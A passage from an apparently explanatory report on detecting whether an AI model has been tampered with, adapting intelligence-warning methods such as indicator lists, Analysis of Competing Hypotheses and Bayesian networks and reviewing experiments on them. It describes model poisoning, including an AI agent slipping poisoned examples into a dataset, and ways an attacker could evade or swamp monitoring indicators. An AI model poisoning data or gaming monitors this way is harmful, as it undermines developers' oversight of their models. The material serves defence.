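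The table above has gaps. For example, it has no indicator for an AI agent that slips poisoned examples into a dataset while doing its assigned work. A company could ask outsiders to design an attack that would set off none of its indicators, then add ones that would have caught it. But each new indicator brings more false alarms, so the list cannot grow indefinitely. Grabo's chronology helps because people can record anomalies in it that fit no indicator.

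A correct warning does not always lead to action. American forces in Korea first detected Chinese troops there in late October 1950. By 15 November the intelligence committee in Washington had reached a judgement that Grabo considers a substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention. The American advance continued, and on 26 November the Chinese launched a massive offensive. Grabo puts much of the blame on the awe that surrounded General MacArthur, who was unwilling to take guidance from Washington. Awe of a celebrated executive could likewise keep an AI company from acting on a warning that its model is compromised, particularly if acting would delay a launch.

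Grabo also complained about colleagues who found a separate harmless explanation for each indication. If an investigator has five signs and an explanation for each that is 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five explanations are right is only about 33%, assuming they are independent. A single harmless cause for all five signs, such as the storage move, would be more convincing.

People often overreact after a failure. Many of the officials surprised by the invasion of Czechoslovakia became convinced that Romania would be next, although there was almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering on its border. Similarly, a developer that has just found a poisoned dataset will probably suspect tampering everywhere for a few months.

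An attacker who knows the list of indicators can avoid some and fake others. He can work at normal hours and leave the logs alone, but compromising a model requires changing something that affects its behaviour, so indicators of that change are harder to evade than indicators of preparation. He might also set off alarms on purpose, sending strange phrases from dozens of accounts until the monitoring team raises its threshold. Giving each watcher only the entries that concern her would make it harder for him to learn the whole list.

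### Scoring warnings

There is very little measured evidence of how well indicator lists work. A National Intelligence University monograph (2024) found little agreement among American intelligence agencies even on what warning is, which makes successes and failures hard to count. Ramsey and Boerner measured whether judges agreed and whether indicators distinguished between hypotheses, but not whether warnings came true. Grabo says that analysts using the method correctly forecast both North Korea's attack in 1950 and China's intervention, but she practised the method herself and gives no count of false warnings.

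Grabo reports two attempts to apply Bayes' rule to old evidence. For Korea, it gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a major Chinese intervention by mid-November 1950. For Cuba, the odds were more than 3 to 1 against Soviet strategic missiles in mid-September 1962, but were even by the end of the first week of October, about a week before the Americans discovered the missiles. She distrusted such exercises because nobody can recreate the confusion in which the original analysts worked. People who know how a crisis ended may also choose evidence that fits the outcome.

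Accuracy is a poor measure of a warning system. Grabo estimated that things are normal about 95% of the time, so an analyst with no information could report "normal" every week and usually be right. Over 100 weeks, five of them abnormal, he would score 95%. A colleague who caught four of the five abnormal weeks but raised ten false alarms would score only 89%, although she would be far more useful. The problem is worse for model compromise, which is presumably much rarer than one week in 20. A company should therefore record sensitivity and false alarms separately.

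Defenders of warning intelligence also object to simple scoring because a successful warning may prevent the event it predicted. The Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba, so the United States never attacked the bases there. Grabo argues that an attack had nevertheless been likely. A Soviet analyst who had warned of one would have been right about the danger, but his warning would have looked like a false alarm.

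The argument is sound, but it could excuse any false alarm. Warnings of model compromise can often be checked, because they concern something that has already happened. If an alarm leads the company to block an edit, it can still read the edit to see whether it contains planted examples, which would confirm the warning, or is an ordinary repair, which would count against it. But when a company closes a suspicious account before its owner has done anything, it may never learn what the owner intended. Such cases should be recorded separately as unresolved, since counting them as successes would overstate the system's accuracy.

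Staged misuse can test the whole list as well as the access software. Suppose trusted employees harmlessly imitate the steps in the table 20 times without telling the watchers, and the watchers report 12 of these imitations. The estimated sensitivity to such attacks is 60%, though with so few trials the true figure could plausibly be from 36% to 81%.

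## Analysis of Competing Hypotheses: how it works and how it performs

When several indicators go off at once, an analyst has to judge which explanation they support. Intelligence agencies often teach a method for this called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst rates how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, published the method in 1999. He thought analysts tended to settle on one explanation and then notice mainly what supported it, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias.

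Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is one of the best-known structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), these techniques spread after the attacks of September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq. A 2004 US law made them compulsory in intelligence work, and official handbooks in the United States and Britain recommend ACH. The American handbook describes ACH as "highly effective" for large amounts of data but cites no evidence for this claim.

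### The eight steps, applied to the worked case

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, summarise Heuer's eight steps:

1. List every plausible hypothesis, though more than seven becomes unmanageable.
2. List the evidence, including anything that is missing.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Work along each row, rating how well the item fits each hypothesis.
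4. Remove items that fit every hypothesis equally well.
5. Work down the columns and draw a tentative conclusion. The likeliest hypothesis is "the one with the least evidence against it".
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is compared with the others.
8. List future events that would suggest the conclusion was wrong.

Ratings usually run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and step 5 adds up only the negative ones.

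The worked case has four hypotheses: tampering, theft only, an operational fault, and a training artefact, meaning an unintended effect of ordinary training. An investigator might rate the evidence like this:

| Evidence | Tampering | Theft only | Operational fault | Training artefact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approaches to two engineers | +1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Out-of-hours write access | +2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
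| Model favours one supplier | +1 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Clean audit | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Same sum without the audit** | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The negative ratings are easy to justify. Copying data does not make a model favour a supplier, a training artefact does not cause logins at night, and a clean audit counts against tampering. No row has the same rating under every hypothesis, so step 4 removes none. The operational fault hypothesis ranks first because none of the evidence contradicts it.

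That answer is reasonable, since an engineer's undocumented repair could explain both the access and the favouritism. But it is fragile, because if the investigator leaves out the audit in step 6, tampering ties with the operational fault for first place. For step 8, she might write that planted examples in the edited file would overturn the conclusion, which at least gives her a reason to look for an old copy of the file.

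### What the scores leave out

The audit has far too much influence on this ranking. A clean result from such a weak test should cut the odds of compromise by only about a fifth. With the worked case's figures, removing the audit raises the probability of compromise from 4.6% to 5.7%, which is too small a change to justify moving tampering into joint first place.

The rating is also uncertain. An investigator who knows how weak the audit is might rate it 0 for tampering, which would put tampering joint first. One who trusts the audit might rate it −2, which would put tampering last. Mandel and colleagues point out that ACH does not define the boundary between −1 and −2, so three analysts who agree about the evidence can produce three different rankings.

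ACH also does not account for prior odds. We gave tampering a prior of 1 in 1,000, but the table would be the same if the prior were 1 in 2. It therefore does not reflect that operational faults are common and tampering is presumably rare.

Only three of the sixteen ratings affect the result. The access record is the strongest sign in the worked case, with a likelihood ratio of 15, but its +2 rating adds nothing to the score for tampering. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the second higher, although almost nothing supports it.

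Heuer wanted analysts to try to disprove hypotheses, as scientists are supposed to do. Mandel and colleagues think this misapplies an idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who was writing about universal claims. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but the claim "someone altered this model" is about one event, and few single facts could refute it.

Strong evidence for one hypothesis normally counts against the others, but ACH reliably records this as negative ratings in their columns only if the evidence is nearly impossible under them. Evidence that is merely unlikely under a hypothesis can still be rated "consistent" with it. For example, out-of-hours access is consistent with an operational fault because a fault could produce it, although few faults do. A rating of +1 doesn't distinguish something a fault could cause from something it usually causes, and the likelihood ratio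 depends on that difference.

The method also has no step to account for related evidence. If the investigator gave each of Lamerton and Roger's five questioning techniques its own row, five clean results would lower the score for tampering from −1 to −5, even though the results are far from independent.

In an experiment reported in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020), ACH did not help people handle related evidence. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) adds that ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent. This tendency was stronger when the overlap was more obvious, apparently because people saw a repeated pattern and copied the ratings.

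Another gap in the table above is that each column assumes a single cause. A recruiter can approach an engineer, someone can work late and a model can have a quirk, all for unrelated reasons. If the signs are independent, such coincidences account for most of the remaining 95% probability in the worked case. The gap is more the investigator's fault than the method's, because ACH allows a fifth column for "several unrelated causes", though the investigator has to think of adding it.

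### The trial with 50 British analysts

The objections above are theoretical, and a crude method can still work well in practice. Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. They randomly assigned 25 to take the organisation's ACH course and then use the method. The other 25 worked however they liked and took the course after the experiment.

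The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captive belonged to. They knew that the Acanda made up 5% of the region's population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. They also had twelve cues, such as the captive's age and language, and knew what percentage of each tribe had each characteristic. For example, 10% of the Acanda were under 40, compared with 90% of the Conda. The captive had taken a truth serum, so the analysts didn't have to consider whether the captive was lying.

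If the cues are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities under Bayes' rule are 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda. Mandel and colleagues measured each analyst's error as the average gap between these figures and the analyst's own.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH | Ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean error | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Total of the four probabilities | 1.77 | 1.54 | 1 |
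| Correlation with the correct order of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Correlation between ratings of the cues and their real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

Random answers would have had a mean error of 0.33, so both groups did only slightly better than chance. The difference of about 0.04 between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = .14), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it. The trial therefore doesn't settle whether ACH does harm, but it makes a large benefit on this task unlikely. Mandel and colleagues conclude that ACH can make assessments worse. Several of their measures point that way, but most of those differences could be due to chance.

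Both groups gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. An analyst might give Conda 50%, Dengo 50%, Bango 40% and Acanda 30% without noticing that these total 170%. When the analysts only had to judge whether the captive was from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to nearly 100% in both groups.

Analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which cues were useful, and the difference was far too large to be chance. But they did not turn this knowledge into better answers. Among analysts working without ACH, those who judged the cues well tended to have smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42). With ACH, the correlation was only −0.10. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working along each row draws attention to the differences between hypotheses, but that the crude scoring rule then discards most of this information. They did not expect this result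 and want it replicated.

The task was also particularly hard for ACH. If an analyst rates a cue −2 when 10% of a tribe matches the captive on it, −1 when 25% does, and gives no negative rating when 40% or more does, all four tribes score −7. The method then cannot choose between them, however carefully the analyst applies it.

A calculation that left out the sizes of the tribes but was otherwise perfect would wrongly put Acanda first at 36%, just ahead of Conda at 33%, even though only one person in twenty is Acanda. Although a defender of the method could fairly call this an unlucky choice of test, a suspected compromise is an even harder case of the same kind, because the prior probability of tampering is much lower than one in twenty.

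### How the analysts worked

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, reviewed the same 50 analysts' written notes. Some totals below are smaller than 25 because the researchers could not judge every measure for every analyst.

| What the analyst did | With ACH | Without ACH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
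| Took account of which evidence was most useful | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Rated evidence by a consistent rule | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched the preceding analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Left at least two tribes tied | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone investigating a rare event. About half of the untrained analysts used the sizes of the tribes, but only three of those using ACH did. ACH allows analysts to use prior odds, but it gives them many other steps to follow.

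Most of the trained analysts did not follow Heuer's rule of counting only the negative ratings. Five did, while 19 added up evidence on both sides, as did most of the untrained analysts. Dhami and colleagues think this approach is better than Heuer's rule because it keeps information that the rule discards. They also note that the UK defence ministry's handbook gives a different rule, in which analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up all the scores.

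The trial therefore tested ACH as people use it after half a day's training, which is not quite ACH as Heuer designed it. An agency deciding whether to keep its ACH course needs to know how people perform after such training. Hardly anyone in the experiment followed all eight steps exactly, so the results may not apply to someone who would, although the tie at −7 suggests that following them would not have helped much here.

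Heuer's fear of confirmation bias also looks exaggerated for this group. Only four of the untrained analysts relied solely on supporting evidence. Sixteen of the 25 drew a table without instructions, and 14 of those tables had the same layout as Heuer's.

### Does it reduce bias?

ACH was originally designed to reduce bias, and one early experiment provides some evidence that it can. According to Dhami and colleagues, Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis, but not among experienced participants, who were less biased to begin with. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it is weak evidence for either result.

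Whitesmith's 2019 experiment used an intelligence scenario to test for confirmation bias and order effects, where people draw different conclusions from the same evidence depending on what they see first. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH reduced neither. Otzipka and Volbert add that confirmation bias affected the ACH ratings. If so, an investigator who already suspects an engineer may rate the late-night access −2 under the hypothesis of an operational fault, where a neutral colleague would rate it +1, and the bias would then look like a result of the analysis.

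Evidence of a compromise might arrive over several months, so order effects matter. An investigator who first hears about the recruiter may interpret the access logs differently from one who first learns that a file needed repair. Drawing up the table after all the evidence is in does not undo these early impressions.

Two studies tested ACH on legal cases. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students either an explanation of ACH or general information about biases. The students read about a suspect and could ask six questions from a list of 24, half of which might produce incriminating information and half exonerating information. Both groups preferred the exonerating questions and gave exonerating evidence more weight. ACH therefore had no bias against the suspect to reduce, and the students apparently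 failed to apply it properly. The experiment provides little evidence about whether ACH would help people who start out biased.

Otzipka and Volbert first tried to bias their 159 participants, who were psychologists and psychology students familiar with how German experts assess the credibility of witnesses. Each participant read a letter and a summary of a phone call from whoever had supposedly hired them (the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court), then the same ambiguous file on alleged child sexual abuse. About half then worked through an ACH table with three hypotheses: the account was true, a deliberate lie or the result of suggestion. The rest followed the standard German procedure, which also requires experts to consider alternative hypotheses but does not prescribe a table.

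The average credibility rating was between 19 and 32 on a 0 to 100 scale in every group, and neither the employer nor ACH made a significant difference. The employer did affect which evidence participants found most compelling. Otzipka and Volbert scored these choices from −1, if they all favoured the defence, to +1, if they all favoured the other side. The average scores of the two sides' experts differed by 0.14 without ACH and by 0.23 with it. Chance could easily explain the increase, but there is no sign that ACH reduced the bias.

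The participants had no previous training in ACH, and there were fewer of them than Otzipka and Volbert had planned, so the study could have missed a small effect. Their comparison is still useful to an AI developer whose investigators already consider several explanations, because it tests what the table adds to that habit. Their 2025 study of ACH in legal proceedings was also discouraging, finding no improvement in how people searched for evidence or recognised which evidence was diagnostic. The second finding conflicts with the British trial, where ACH users were much better at judging the cues.

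### Vaguer evidence

Because real investigators seldom know exact figures, such as that 10% of a group is under 40, Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates evidence that looked more like an intelligence report. In each of six cases, participants judged whether a gang member or a street artist had made some graffiti. They received a background check with one answer rated "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants whose reliability was graded on a NATO scale.

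Because these cases had no correct answers, Karvetski and Mandel checked whether people's judgements were consistent. Before seeing the cases, participants had translated each phrase and grade into a number, so the researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate what those numbers implied. Participants also judged pairs of cases that were identical except that the two sides were swapped.

ACH did not improve any of the measures. Across the paired cases, judgements that should have been the same differed by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = .051). Both groups were also far too cautious. After adjustment to add up to 100%, their probabilities were on average 13 points away from 50%, but their own assessments of the evidence implied a distance of 33 points.

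ACH users also gave weight to uninformative evidence. If a participant thinks an informant is right half the time, the informant's statement is no more informative than a coin toss. Yet in the ACH tables, such statements had about a third as much effect as perfectly reliable ones. At an AI company, three worthless rumours that an engineer is disloyal could therefore count for almost as much as one reliable record that clears him.

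### The layout of the table

*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024) reports two experiments that tested only the table, not the whole method. In the first, 161 staff and students at a British university chose between two hypotheses using twelve items of evidence. The problem was designed so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, while those who considered the evidence against each hypothesis, with or without the supporting evidence, would choose B.

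| Layout | Chose A, as if counting only support |
| --- | --- |
| Hypotheses in columns, as in ACH | 34 of 55 (61.8%) |
| Hypotheses in rows | 20 of 51 (39.2%) |
| A paragraph about each hypothesis | 37 of 55 (67.3%) |

Putting hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns did more to prevent one-sided reading than Heuer's layout, which has them the other way round. The paper suggests that people find it easier to read all the evidence about one hypothesis along a line. The study used one problem with two hypotheses, and its participants were mostly women of about 20 with no experience of analysis, so it would be rash to redesign every form on this evidence, though turning a table round takes no extra effort. The layout made no difference to whether participants noticed changes in the credibility of the evidence. About three-quarters did in every group.

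The second experiment gave similar problems, in Heuer's layout, to 62 Dutch military intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Their answers suggested that 41 of them (66%) weighed evidence on both sides, 12 (19%) counted only support, and nine (15%) counted only contradictions, as ACH requires. When the credibility of the evidence changed, 98% of those who weighed both sides changed their answer accordingly, compared with three of the nine who counted only contradictions. Although that last group was small, the experiment, like the British trial, gives little reason to train analysts to stop weighing both sides.

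### Adjusting and averaging probabilities

Mandel and colleagues got much better results by correcting the analysts' answers afterwards. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%. If an analyst had answered 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%, they took five points off each. This reduced the mean error across all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15. They then averaged the adjusted answers, which reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original. Averaging the answers of just three analysts produced most of the benefit. Giving more weight to analysts whose answers had been more coherent did not help.

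However, averaging also reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount. Random answers average out at about 25% for each tribe, and anyone who wrote 25% four times would have had an error of about 0.14, which is lower than the typical analyst's, even after adjustment. Much of the improvement therefore came from cancelling out extreme answers, which requires no expertise. The analysts did know something, because averaging more of their answers steadily improved the ranking of the tribes, while averaging more random answers did not.

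Someone who ignored all twelve cues and copied down the sizes of the tribes would have had an error of about 0.10, almost as low as that of all 50 analysts combined. But this person would have wrongly picked the Dengo, the largest tribe, as the most likely.

Karvetski and colleagues also found that adjusting and averaging judgements produced large gains in accuracy. Karvetski and Mandel report that, in that experiment, averages of people's judgements were more accurate before they used ACH than after, and that this advantage grew with group size.

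An AI developer could copy the procedure by asking three people to estimate the probabilities separately before they discuss the case. It should take more care than the British trial needed to when adjusting the estimates to add up to 100%, because one of its hypotheses is very unlikely. Suppose an investigator gives tampering 5%, theft alone 35%, an operational fault 60% and a training artefact 60%, which makes 160%. Dividing each figure by 1.6 leaves tampering at about 3%. The trial's method, which replaces the estimates with the nearest set of probabilities that adds up to 100%, would reduce tampering to zero. Division would also have given slightly better results in the trial.

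Averaging can also mislead, because it pulls estimates towards the middle. This helped in the trial, where the correct probabilities were all between 8% and 46%. But if two investigators put the probability of tampering at 2% and 4%, and a third who has forgotten the prior odds puts it at 60%, the average is 22%. The median, 4%, would be safer. Neither corrects the error if all three forget the prior odds, so someone should state a prior before they begin.

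### The case for using it anyway

Many practitioners value ACH for benefits that measures of accuracy don't capture. In *Thinking in Columns, Not Tunnels*, Houck, who has taught the method to forensic scientists for years, calls it one of the most underused tools in criminal investigation. He argues that structured techniques make reasoning explicit and open to challenge. A manager who sees the table can ask why the audit got −1, instead of having only the conclusion "probably an operational fault" to accept or reject.

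The experiments only partly support this. Fifteen of the 25 ACH users checked their assumptions, compared with one of the other analysts. But nine of the 25 reached a conclusion that did not match their own table, and only one rated the evidence consistently. A reviewer who trusted those tables would have misunderstood how the analysts reached their answers. A reviewer could also have spotted the mismatches and sent the work back, but nobody in the trial had that job, so whether ACH works better with a reviewer is an open question.

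Supporters also say that ACH makes people write down alternatives they would otherwise have ignored. This may be its most valuable feature, but the trials described here barely tested it, because the British analysts, the Canadian graduates and the German psychologists were all given the hypotheses. Real investigators have to think of them, and leaving one out can be disastrous. The FBI might have drawn a faultless table of CIA suspects and still missed Robert Hanssen, who worked for the FBI. An instruction to list every hypothesis would plausibly help, but investigators can do that without using the rest of the method.

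The objection that the main trial was unrealistic has some merit, because the trial supplied every probability and real investigators have almost none. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why ACH should work better on harder problems when it did not help with an easy one. But a method for organising confusing evidence might only be useful when the evidence is confusing. The Canadian experiment is stronger evidence against the objection, because it used vague evidence of uneven reliability and ACH still did not help. However, each of its cases had only three items of evidence, and neither trial tested ACH on large amounts of data, which is where the American handbook recommends it.

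There is fair evidence that ACH makes people consider which evidence is useful, but no good evidence that it makes their conclusions more accurate or less biased. An investigator of a possible compromise could reasonably keep the table and drop the scoring rule. In each cell she could write how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and add a first row for the prior odds. For the access record, probabilities of 0.3 under tampering and 0.02 for a sound model are much more informative than scores of +2 and +1.

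This version has not been shown to work either. Karvetski and colleagues also tested a technique based on Bayes' theorem, and it improved accuracy no more than ACH did. For a developer, the main advantage of this version is that mistakes are easier to find. If the investigator has left the prior odds out of her table, a colleague will see an empty row.

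## Other techniques for judging ambiguous evidence, and their record

ACH is one of several dozen structured techniques for intelligence analysts, and researchers have tested most of the others even less. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, found only a few tests of these techniques, with mixed results. In 2000, for example, the Joint Military Intelligence College published two experiments on structured hypothesis testing by military analysts. The method markedly improved their accuracy in one experiment and made little difference in the other.

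### Why the reviews disagree

Artner and colleagues also read 63 documents by American intelligence agencies. Eighteen used a structured technique, even if only in a box or an appendix, and these generally considered a broader range of outcomes than the rest. This is almost true by definition, because the most common technique was to write alternative scenarios, which cover several outcomes. The researchers did not check whether the documents had turned out to be right. The documents that used techniques also dealt mainly with future events, whereas whether someone has altered a model is a question about the past. For questions about the past or present, Artner and colleagues thought scenarios were probably unsuitable and assumptions checks were more promising.

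Coulthart was more positive in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. He reviewed 12 techniques using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, and found moderate to strong evidence for three: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view. He also found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which supports ACH's table but undermines its scoring rule. His own experiment had a similar result, but it had only 21 participants.

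Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argued that structured techniques can make judgements worse, for example by replacing one bias with its opposite. An analyst who has heard many warnings about overconfidence may become underconfident. Some analysts are underconfident to begin with, as Mandel and Barnes found when they examined more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts.

The techniques can also add noise, meaning random differences between people who judge the same facts, or between one person's judgements on different days. Each extra step can add more. In the worked case, if the investigator's estimate of each of the four likelihood ratios is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product of the ratios will typically be wrong by a factor of about four. Instead of 4.6%, she might arrive at 1.2% or 16%. A single overall guess that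 was typically wrong by a factor of three would be less noisy, though harder to check.

These reviews reached different conclusions largely because they used different criteria. Artner and colleagues judged whether documents were broad and clearly reasoned, Coulthart counted benefits such as creativity, and Chang and colleagues cared most about accuracy. A technique can help an analyst consider more explanations and set out her reasoning better without making her final probability more accurate. Coulthart's review also came before the British trial of ACH and the other discouraging experiments that followed it. Chang and colleagues argued mostly from theory, which gives good reason to test the techniques but does not show that they fail.

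### Checking key assumptions

An assumptions check starts with a written list of what must be true for the conclusion to hold. Artner and colleagues read a CIA assessment that examined four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each, the analysts asked what supported or contradicted it, what information was missing, what would follow if it was wrong, and whether it had once been right but no longer was.

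An investigator can add a figure for how much each assumption matters. In the worked case, where the probability of compromise is 4.6%, her list might look like this:

| Assumption | Probability of compromise if it is wrong | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The log shows local time, so the access really was out of hours | 0.3% | Compare the log's clock with another system's |
| No repair explains both the access and the favouritism | 0.2% | Compare old versions of the file |
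| One recruiter made both approaches | Nearly 9% | Compare the messages |
| The audit catches 20% of compromised models | 5.7% if it catches none | Run it on models with planted loyalties |
| One model in 1,000 is compromised | 33% if it is one in 100 | No quick check exists |

The first two checks might take an hour, and either could nearly settle the question. The audit would take much longer to check and hardly matters.

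Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether individual techniques, including assumptions checks, reduce the errors they are meant to reduce. Assumptions checks are limited because people can list only the assumptions they notice. The FBI's belief that the mole it was looking for worked for the CIA belonged on such a list, but someone on the team would first have had to recognise it as an assumption.

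### Assigned and sincere dissent

In devil's advocacy, a manager appoints someone to argue against the team's conclusion. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared appointed advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. People who heard sincere dissent produced more and better ideas than people who heard an appointed advocate, even one they knew believed what he was arguing. Artner and colleagues cite this work among studies which found that an advocate does not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes leaves them more confident in the view they already held. This may be because they feel they have heard the other side.

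Coulthart's favourable verdict may be consistent with this. He found that conflict tends to improve analysis, and real disagreement may be a better source of conflict than role-playing.

Bayes' rule also suggests that a colleague's sincere doubt that a model is compromised is some evidence against compromise, because she would be less likely to doubt it if the case were strong. This holds only if her doubt rests on something the investigator has not already counted. An appointed advocate would object however strong the case was, so his objection has a likelihood ratio of 1, and only his arguments can count as evidence.

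A developer should therefore look for real dissenters before appointing a devil's advocate, which makes more sense when everyone agrees. It could ask each investigator for a private estimate, then have those with the highest and lowest figures write down their reasons, and attach both notes to the report. Such notes would have made it harder for the FBI to omit its own staff's doubts about Brian Kelley's guilt from its report to prosecutors.

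### Imagining that the conclusion was wrong

In a premortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. Investigators can do the same with a conclusion. For example, they might imagine that a year has passed since they cleared the model and that it turned out to be compromised.

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave more reasons for an event when they imagined it had definitely happened than when it was uncertain. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic and found that a premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did.

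Chang and colleagues object that lower confidence is an improvement only for people who start out overconfident. It is also unclear what lower confidence would mean here, since an investigator who put the probability of compromise at 4.6% and then became less sure could move to 2% or to 20%. Inventing stories can also make predictions less accurate, as writing scenarios did in two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that Artner and colleagues describe. Defenders of scenarios reply that scenarios are meant to prepare policymakers, not to predict. The same defence works for a premortem if the team changes no probabilities until it has checked its stories.

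Used that way, a premortem could help a team think of hypotheses, a step the ACH experiments barely tested. The team should run one whether it has cleared or condemned the model. Imagining that a cleared model was compromised might lead someone to ask whether a supplier had delivered the favourable reviews, and imagining that a condemned model was sound might prompt a question about late repairs. Members should write their lists alone before they meet, since Coulthart found that working face to face makes people less creative.

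### Guidance without a fixed order

Most structured techniques prescribe a sequence of steps. Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018), in *User-Centered Design and Experimentation to Develop Effective Software for Evidence-Based Reasoning*, describe the TRACE project, which developed software that supports analysts' reasoning but lets them choose the order of the steps. The team found that light structure worked better than rigid structure. In one experiment, online volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree solved invented cases using TRACE, a technique with a set order, or no technique. TRACE users produced the best reasoning. The researchers scored the quality of the reasoning, so the result does not show that TRACE users reached the right answer more often.

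Flexibility suits an investigation in which evidence arrives late and out of order, because the investigator may have to reopen her list of hypotheses, and a fixed sequence discourages that. But she may also use the freedom to skip tedious steps, such as estimating the prior odds. A form could reduce that risk by requiring entries for the prior odds, the innocent explanations and the missing records, while letting her complete and revise them in any order.

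### Drawing the links between signs

In the worked case, allowing for a possible shared cause of two signs lowered the probability of compromise from 4.6% to about 1%. A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows such causes. Each node stands for something uncertain, such as whether tampering occurred. Each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect, and the arrows may not form a loop. Each node also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of its direct causes. When someone enters a finding, software uses these tables to update the probabilities in the rest of the network.

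The investigator would draw arrows from "tampering" to "out-of-hours access" and to "favours one supplier", then two more arrows from "repair" to the same signs. The table for the access might be:

| Tampering | Repair | Probability of out-of-hours access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 0.011 |
| No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

The first figure is lower than the earlier 2% for sound models because that 2% included models with a repair. When she enters both signs, the approaches and the clean audit, the probability of a repair rises from 0.9% to about 89%, and the probability of tampering rises from 0.1% to about 1%. If she then confirms the repair, the probability of tampering falls back to about 0.2%, because the repair accounts for the signs. This pattern is called explaining away, and experiments show that people have difficulty with it.

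*BARD* (Nicholson and Korb, 2020) describes a system that helps small groups build Bayesian networks online after a short course. At each step, such as choosing the nodes or drawing the arrows, members work alone before they can see each other's work. The group then discusses the versions, and one member, acting as facilitator, submits a joint report.

In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) tested BARD by randomly assigning 256 people either to one of 25 teams that used it or to a group of 58 who worked alone. Those who worked alone had Google's office software, a guide to good reasoning and lessons in calculating probabilities by hand. Markers gave points for correct answers and for the observations that justified them.

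| Problem | Teams with BARD, share of points | Individuals, share of points | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking and cancer | 57% | 27% | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error, parts 1 and 2 (explaining away) | 47% and 62% | 23% and 18% | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack, parts 1 and 2 (related evidence) | 23% and 34% | 10% and 19% | 1.4 |

The effect size is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individuals' scores. Values above 1 are rare for structured techniques. The advantage was smallest on the Cyberattack problem, which is the closest to a compromise investigation because its difficulty comes from related pieces of evidence. Even with BARD, teams earned at most about a third of the points on that problem, although people who answer correctly often lose points for omitting observations from their explanations.

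The comparison mixes two advantages, since the BARD users had both a network and teammates, and Korb and colleagues did not test groups without BARD. About five members of each team took part in a typical week. If scores followed a bell curve, the best of five reports written separately would beat the average individual's by about 1.2 standard deviations without any network. Real teams cannot always tell which report is best, so the benefit of numbers alone would be smaller. In an earlier experiment with people working alone, the network software had an effect of 0.8 over a word processor. Networks therefore probably help, but by less than the figures in the table suggest.

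Their problems also stated every probability, and a developer would have to guess most of them. The number of probabilities grows quickly with the number of causes, and a sign with five possible causes needs a table of 32. An investigator can still get much of the benefit by drawing the arrows and leaving out most of the numbers. If two signs have arrows from the same innocent cause, she knows not to multiply their ratios as if they were independent.

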